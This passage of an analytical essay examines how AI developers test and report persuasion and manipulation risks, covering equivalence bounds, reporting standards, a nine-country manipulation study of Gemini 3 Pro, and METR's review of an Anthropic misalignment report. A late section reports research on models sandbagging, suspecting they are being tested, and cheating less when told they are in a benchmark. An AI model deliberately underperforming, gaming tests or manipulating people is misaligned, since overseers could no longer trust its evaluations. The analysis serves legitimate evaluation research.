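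Singh also analysed 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, using published answers to individual questions. In about 71 percent of them, the difference was not significant, but the data also didn't show that the two models were within 2 points of each other. Many of these tests were small, and the comparisons aren't a random sample of compression research. Still, they show how often "no significant difference" can mean only that the test was inconclusive.

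Singh warns against treating the audit as an estimate for the whole field. It covers 16 sources, and one person did it with the help of language models. I still think it is the most relevant count for rule-out claims, because it is the only one that checked for a bound. The people making these claims also had a reason to want the two models to look alike, as a developer does when comparing a new model with one it has already released.

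Readers also need to know which model the evaluator tested and how. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,668 academic papers that tested AI systems. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21 percent of the papers that tested such models stated anywhere in the text whether the mode was on. More than half of all the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about a whole class of AI systems. If a persuasion study didn't state whether the mode was on, readers would not know whether its interval applied to the model at its most capable.

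### Two developer reports against the list

The table compares two reports, both described earlier, against the six items. Google DeepMind ran a human study of Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI had Grok 4.20 play MakeMeSay, the codeword game. Two reports are too few to show what is typical of the industry.

| | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 610 people, but unclear how many talked to each model | Not given |
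| Unit of analysis | People | Games, with no number of codewords |
| Estimate | "No significant difference" from the previous model; a later model's card gives a highest odds ratio of 3.6 | An 8 percent win rate |
| Interval | None in the text for the difference between the models | None |
| Bound | An alert threshold, with no published value | None |
| Models and outcomes | Two models, one in several versions; beliefs, donations and petitions | Two models, but only the single-agent version of Grok 4.20; one game |

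Google DeepMind published much more than xAI, but outsiders don't know how many people talked to each model, so they can estimate the precision of its comparison between models only within a range. Neither company gave both the interval and the bound that a reader needs to check a rule-out claim.

The capability tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 do not include a persuasion assessment, so there is no result to check. OpenAI has not shown that the model lacks the capability, but it also has not presented a null result from a weak test as evidence.

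### What the STREAM standard asks for

The most detailed standard for this kind of reporting, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers chemical and biological capabilities rather than persuasion or deception. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and set out 28 criteria for describing benchmark tests. A reviewer gives a model report full, partial or no credit on each criterion that applies.

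Several criteria match the six items closely. A report should state the number of test questions, the number of times the developer ran the test, and a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty. It should also state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test. It should describe what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion, and say whether the developer registered this publicly or with a credible third party.

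McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM is not sufficient for studies with human participants, for which they offer only preliminary guidance in an appendix. For a persuasion study, evaluators would also have to report the size of each group, what the control group read, how many people dropped out and which topics participants discussed.

STREAM also lets the evaluator choose the measure of uncertainty, and different measures can make the same result look much more or less certain. Suppose a model always gets the same 23 questions right on a 48-question test. If the evaluator runs the test ten times, the score is 48 percent every time, and an interval based on the variation between runs has zero width. An interval for how the model would do on other questions of the same kind extends about 14 percentage points either side. A persuasion study that repeats the same few topics has the same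 problem, so its report should state which variation the interval covers.

Another gap is that a developer can apply the threshold to the score without accounting for its uncertainty. In one of the standard's model answers, an imaginary developer treats a score below 60 percent as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A model that scored 58 percent with an interval from 52 to 64 would pass, although its true score could easily be above 60. For a rule-out claim, the developer should check that the upper end of the interval is below the threshold.

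McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess only how evaluations are reported. A developer could therefore earn full credit for a clear account of a badly designed test, or of a test that showed its model to be dangerous. But readers would have the information they need to notice either problem.

### How three model reports measured up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met any of the other seven, which included stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

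The reports often left out different information. For example, all three companies used versions of a test of practical virology knowledge. Google DeepMind reported labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two reported the experts' scores but no intervals. As a result, no single report gave readers everything they needed to judge whether the model really differed from the experts.

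The same test shows how much a result can depend on the question format. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. When they later ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Anyone who took the equal scores as evidence that o3 was no more capable than o1 would probably have been wrong. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version, but readers would also have needed to know that this version could hide an improvement.

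The comparison is limited as evidence about persuasion because it covers only three reports and one kind of danger, and leaves out human studies. The three people who wrote it also helped write STREAM, although they invited the companies to dispute their assessments. Reed and colleagues' overall impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time, so the same companies might do better today.

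### What governments ask for

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a bound, because it calls for measurable risk tiers and a safety margin for uncertainty. A regulator with access to the full documents could compare a result with a tier, but the public may see only a summary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on automated tests of language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until March 2026. The guidance is more relevant to games between models than to studies with people. In a separate announcement, *New Report*, NIST warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately or may confuse different notions of performance. The 48-question test is an example of such confusion, since a score on those particular questions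 is not the same as a score on questions of that kind in general.

Government bodies in several countries also work together on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), covers how to run automated evaluations but explicitly excludes how to interpret the results, so it offers no guidance on whether a low score rules out a capability. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and most testing of AI agents.

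ISED, the Canadian government department responsible for innovation and industry, proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74 to 89 percent. If another model scores 87, the intervals overlap, and there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better.

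Overlap between confidence intervals is only a rough guide when both models answer the same questions, because the precision of the comparison depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose the second model scores 4 points higher on a 100-question test. If the models disagreed on only four questions, the interval for the gap would extend about 4 points either side. If they disagreed on 30, it would extend about 11 points either side. Readers can't tell from the two scores how often the models disagreed, which is one reason Singh wants developers to release the result for every question. Evaluators who test two models on the same codewords or starting positions could likewise release the result of every game.

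The Canadian guidance does not call for evaluators to state a bound in advance. The European code calls for something close to one but lets companies keep much of the evidence private. A persuasion report that followed both would come closer to what a reader needs than one that followed any single official document.

### METR's review of a wider risk claim

Developers also make rule-out claims that rest on a long argument instead of a single test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims the company did not intend, is low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that widespread, severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

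METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

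These conclusions are compatible. A best guess is like a point estimate, and ruling something out is like showing that the upper end of the interval is below the bound. The doubt about detection is the same concern as low power in a persuasion study.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's feedback did not change their conclusions. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

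Outside review can lead a company to change its case. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of another part of an Anthropic risk report, on AI systems automating research. In the original version, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In the updated version, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

### Why developers report less

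Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the prompts that made a model most manipulative would help people who want to manipulate others, and publishing test questions could let later models train on the answers. Companies also want to protect commercial information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

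None of these reasons justifies leaving out the sample size or the interval in a persuasion study. Knowing that 2,000 people talked to a model, or that its effect was probably below 1.3 points, would not help anyone manipulate people or build a better model. The equivalence bound is a little more sensitive because explaining it in detail might describe a realistic way to cause harm, but a company can publish the number without that description.

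When information really is dangerous, ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues similarly allow a company to leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. This works only if the third party can disclose its own doubts. METR could not publish much of the evidence behind its October assessment, but it had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

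Time pressure is another reason. McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams work on model reports under aggressive commercial schedules. This pressure can explain mistakes and rushed interpretation, but it's a poor excuse for leaving out an interval, which takes seconds to calculate once the data are ready. A company can also choose its bound months before the model is finished.

Recruiting enough people for an equivalence test may take only days. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a British experiment on whether people are harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. The researchers preregistered their equivalence bounds, planned for 1,500 participants, and collected the data in six days. One of their equivalence tests had 89 percent power if the true effect was zero. A test with a much stricter bound would need far more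 people, but a developer could run a study of this size within most release schedules.

The most serious reason is that developers base their decisions on many kinds of evidence, so a bound for one study can't settle the whole question. They may combine a human study, a game, expert opinion and experience with earlier models, with no formula for weighting them. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have justifiable reasons to prefer this approach to fixed rules.

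Someone who combines several results needs to know how uncertain each one is. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to have no effect or an effect of concern, and runs five independent studies, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting the effect of concern. If all five are nonsignificant, the probability of that effect should fall from 50 to 18 percent, which is useful evidence. If the five results are instead closely related measures from the same participants, they may be worth little more than one study, and the probability should fall only to about 42 percent. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report just lists five nonsignificant results.

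Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise for companies that don't want to bind themselves to a rule. Before testing, a company would publish an indicative list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expected. It could still reach a different conclusion if it learned something new. For a persuasion study, the company might say it would reconsider a release if it could not exclude a 2-point increase over the previous model. If it could not exclude that increase and released the model anyway, it would have to explain why.

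## What can a precise result still fail to show?

A confidence interval covers only sampling error, which arises because a study includes only some of the possible people or games. It doesn't cover mistakes in the choice of topic, prompt or outcome. If an evaluator gives the model a poor prompt, adding participants produces a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

A larger study can make false reassurance more likely if it captures only part of a model's effect. Suppose a developer sets a bound of 5 points on a 0–100 scale, the model's true effect is exactly 5 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 18 points. If the study captures the whole effect, the model passes an upper-bound test 5 percent of the time, whatever the sample size. If a weak prompt elicits only 3 of the 5 points, the model passes about 20 percent of the time with 100 people per group, about 54 percent with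 500, and almost always with 10,000.

### One model in three domains and three countries

The best evidence on how much the setting matters comes from Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies, one each on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for Gemini 3 Pro, which they tested on 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India).

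About a third of the participants read flip cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal, for at least five exchanges. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with about half of these people, and told it not to deceive the others or invent misinformation.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the favoured end of the scale, and as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. They also recorded whether people agreed to a step such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and whether they gave up or risked part of a bonus payment. The table gives odds ratios compared with the flip cards, with 95% intervals.

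| Domain | Told to manipulate? | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Agreed to a step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| | No | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Yes | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
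| | No | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Yes | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| | No | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

A developer that set an odds ratio of 2 as its bound and tested only health could have ruled out an effect that large on every outcome it tested, because the highest upper end of any interval in health is 1.82. In finance, though, all four intervals for belief change lie entirely above 2. The health studies had more than 3,000 participants, so the developer's mistake would have come from the choice of domain, not a small sample.

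Part of the gap between domains comes from the flip cards. In health, 58 percent of people who read them strengthened their belief, compared with 17 percent in finance. Among people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate, the figures were 59 percent in health and 49 percent in finance. The odds ratio of 1.04 in health therefore reflects effective cards as well as a less effective chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues note that the health cards were written as focus-group reviews, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. A bound measured against one control text may not hold against another.

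In the health condition without instructions to manipulate, the model did significantly worse than the cards (p = 0.041 after correction for multiple tests). Only 50 percent of the people who talked to it strengthened their belief. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging. Participants in this condition rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The result is weak evidence that the model cannot manipulate people about health. Among people who started out preferring the other supplement, 41 percent changed sides without the instructions and 55 percent did with them.

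### Would the same bound hold in another country?

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise tests, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only five. Indian participants were more likely to agree to a step and to commit money in the health and policy studies, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

These tests don't show whether the model was more or less persuasive in India, because the researchers pooled the people who talked to it with those who read flip cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate regardless of whether they used the chatbot or the cards. To isolate the model's effect, researchers would have to compare the chatbot with the cards in each country and then test the difference between the two results.

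Comparing countries would be much less precise. For flipped beliefs about policy, the odds ratio's interval of 1.64 to 2.69 uses data from all three countries. With a third of the participants, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 3.2. The researchers would have 80 percent power to detect a difference between two countries only if the odds ratio in one were about 2.4 times as large as in the other. A developer therefore can't use the pooled interval as a bound for India, or use a nonsignificant difference between countries to show that one bound fits all of them.

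A developer could instead test many settings and calculate a prediction interval, as with the varied studies in the meta-analysis of human and AI persuasion, but three domains are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies. The studies also leave out some settings that might matter most. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance, as well as voice and video, among subjects for future work.

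### Counting manipulative tactics instead

Human studies are expensive, so a developer might prefer to count manipulative tactics in a model's replies and treat a low count as reassuring. Akbulut and colleagues counted these tactics in the policy studies, using a language model as the judge. At least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it was not.

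The model used tactics more than three times as often in the first condition, but strengthened people's beliefs at nearly the same rate, 56 percent compared with 55 percent. That difference is nonsignificant, which alone would prove little. But the 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the published counts, is about −4 to +6 percentage points, so the extra tactics probably didn't add much on this outcome.

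The instructions did raise the share of people who strengthened their beliefs, by 7 percentage points in finance and 9 in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies, so it is unknown whether the tactics caused those increases. Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while vilifying a group of people and casting doubt on sources such as the news were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

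The counts also depend on who the model is talking to. When another AI model played the participant, the share of replies containing a tactic rose to 64.5 percent with the instructions and 22.3 percent without them. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people believe and do.

### Did the evaluators draw out the model's full ability?

A model that refuses to cooperate can pass a very precise test. Suppose it moves opinion by 10 points when it argues for a view but refuses to argue in 80 percent of conversations, so its average effect is 2 points. With 10,000 people per group, the developer could rule out an average effect above about 2.4 points. That limit would accurately describe the model as tested, but someone who found a way around the refusals could use it to move opinion by 10 points.

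A poor prompt also makes a precise test understate what a model can do, and this is harder to notice. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to use facts and evidence. A developer who tested the basic prompt with 2,000 people per group would probably have ruled out a 10-point effect, even though the better prompt produced a larger one. Finding the better prompt takes some trial and error, since two strategies borrowed from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction.

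Developers who conclude that a model is safe because it did badly in tests are making an inability argument: the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out what such an argument has to include. The template concerns cyberattacks, but it also suits persuasion:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways to cause serious harm, specifying who would do it, how and to whom. One example might be a fraudster who uses the model to talk retired people into transferring their savings.
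2. It chooses a proxy task that it can test safely, such as persuading participants in a study to give up part of a bonus. It also has to show that a model that fails at the proxy would fail at the real thing, which would be hard to do for a narrow game such as MakeMeSay.
3. It tests the model on the proxy and shows that the evaluators drew out as much ability as the imagined attacker could.

An equivalence test supports only part of the third step. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually attach a probability to each claim. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that the measured effect was below its bound, 80 percent sure that the proxy was adequate, and 80 percent sure that the elicitation was adequate. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all three claims hold is 63 percent. A study with unlimited participants would raise that probability only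 to 64 percent. The developer would learn more from a better proxy or more determined elicitation.

### Can any test set an upper limit?

Some researchers think this problem has no solution. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can show that a model has at least a certain ability but cannot establish an upper limit. A model that fails may succeed later with better tools or further training, and evaluators have no principled way to know when they have found the best method.

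The main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw. It succeeded in 5 percent of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded in 71 percent of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. A larger version of the original test wouldn't have revealed that potential. With 50 successes in 1,000 independent trials, for instance, the 95% interval would run from 3.8 to 6.5 percent.

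A developer can reply with a more limited claim. For misuse, it needs to know only what the people it is worried about could get the model to do, not everything the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could work for this in principle, if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training and the ability to train the model specifically for persuasion. But they lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough.

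Goemans and colleagues recommend improving prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain, and setting conservative thresholds so that an unexpected improvement in the real world doesn't immediately make the model dangerous. Results from Hackenburg and colleagues give some idea of how conservative a threshold for persuasion should be. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 percent, and better prompts increased it by up to 27 percent. If a developer tested a model without either method and both gains applied in full, the effect would nearly double. To rule out an effect of 10 points, the developer would then need an upper limit of about 5.2 points in its own test.

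This margin covers only methods that researchers had tried by 2025. The cyber example, where success rose fourteenfold, shows that a margin based on past gains can be far too small. Gains in persuasion have been more modest so far, which makes a limited claim more plausible there, especially for a model well below its bound. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* similarly says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold then matter more.

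A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models can sometimes do this when prompted to, but had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of runs. Such suspicion may affect results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which telling a related model it was in a benchmark cut its cheating from 34 to 7 percent.

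Training a model on examples of successful persuasion can give some evidence against sandbagging, because a model that was holding back might then improve sharply. Goemans and colleagues caution that this check can fail if the examples are poor or the model learns little from them.

### Many outcomes, many versions

Gemini 3 Pro passes 18 of the 24 comparisons in the table if the bound is an odds ratio of 2. A claim that the model is below the bound on every outcome requires all 24 to pass, so these results don't support it. In four of the six failures, the whole interval is above the bound.

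The model also passes all 12 comparisons that measure what people agreed to do or pay. A developer that decided in advance that only behaviour mattered could legitimately report ruling out an odds ratio of 2 for those actions. The same report would be misleading if the developer chose behaviour after seeing the results for beliefs.

When a model has to pass every test, each test can use the usual 5 percent cutoff, but adding outcomes makes an acceptable model less likely to pass. An acceptable model with an 80 percent chance of passing each of 12 independent tests has only a 7 percent chance of passing them all. Restoring the overall chance to 80 percent takes about 2.3 times as many people per test. Outcomes from the same participants are usually correlated, so the actual increase in sample size would be smaller, which is fairly modest given how much broader the claim is.

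If a developer tests 12 independent outcomes at a 5 percent cutoff and needs only one to pass, the risk of false reassurance is 46 percent when all the true effects are exactly at the bound. To report whichever outcome passed while keeping the overall risk near 5 percent, the developer would need a cutoff of about 0.4 percent for each test. Even then, it could claim only that the effect on that one outcome was below the bound.

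Ordinary corrections for multiple tests, like the one in Anthropic's 2024 study, don't solve this problem. In the policy studies, correction raised the p-value for the model's effect on donations from roughly 0.06 to 0.116, but the higher p-value doesn't make the effect any more likely to be small.

Developers also choose among versions of a model. Suppose a company trains ten versions whose true effects are all exactly at the bound, tests each in a separate study, and releases one that passes. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. Retesting the chosen version on new participants and using only the second result brings the risk for that version back to 5 percent. Before testing, companies can also select tasks on which the model is likely to do badly. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could encourage this, and suggest that outsiders check the choice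 of tasks.

### When does a bound expire?

A bound applies only to the version the evaluators tested, with the tools it had and conversations of the length they allowed. Engineers in other industries limit safety claims in the same way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The system's owners maintain that argument from the start of development until they retire the system.

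A model can change a lot while keeping the same name. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points were less than eight months apart, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to further training rather than a larger model. A bound on the August version would have been a poor guide to the March version.

The result also depends on how people use the model. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, so a developer that tested only written messages would have set its bound too low for a chatbot. Nobody can tell from nine-minute conversations what a model could do over months of daily contact if it remembered everything the person had said.

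Alert thresholds like Google DeepMind's are meant to leave room for future changes. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap between the warning and the danger may be smaller than developers expect, and that a dangerous ability may appear without any warning sign. In the persuasion experiments, the change between the two versions of GPT-4o would have been enough to cross a 2-point gap.

Goemans and colleagues would require developers to keep watching for new threats after release, revise the argument when circumstances change, and be able to take the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If a developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies that they can retrain for persuasion and connect to new tools. The original bound doesn't cover those altered copies, and the developer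 may never learn about them.
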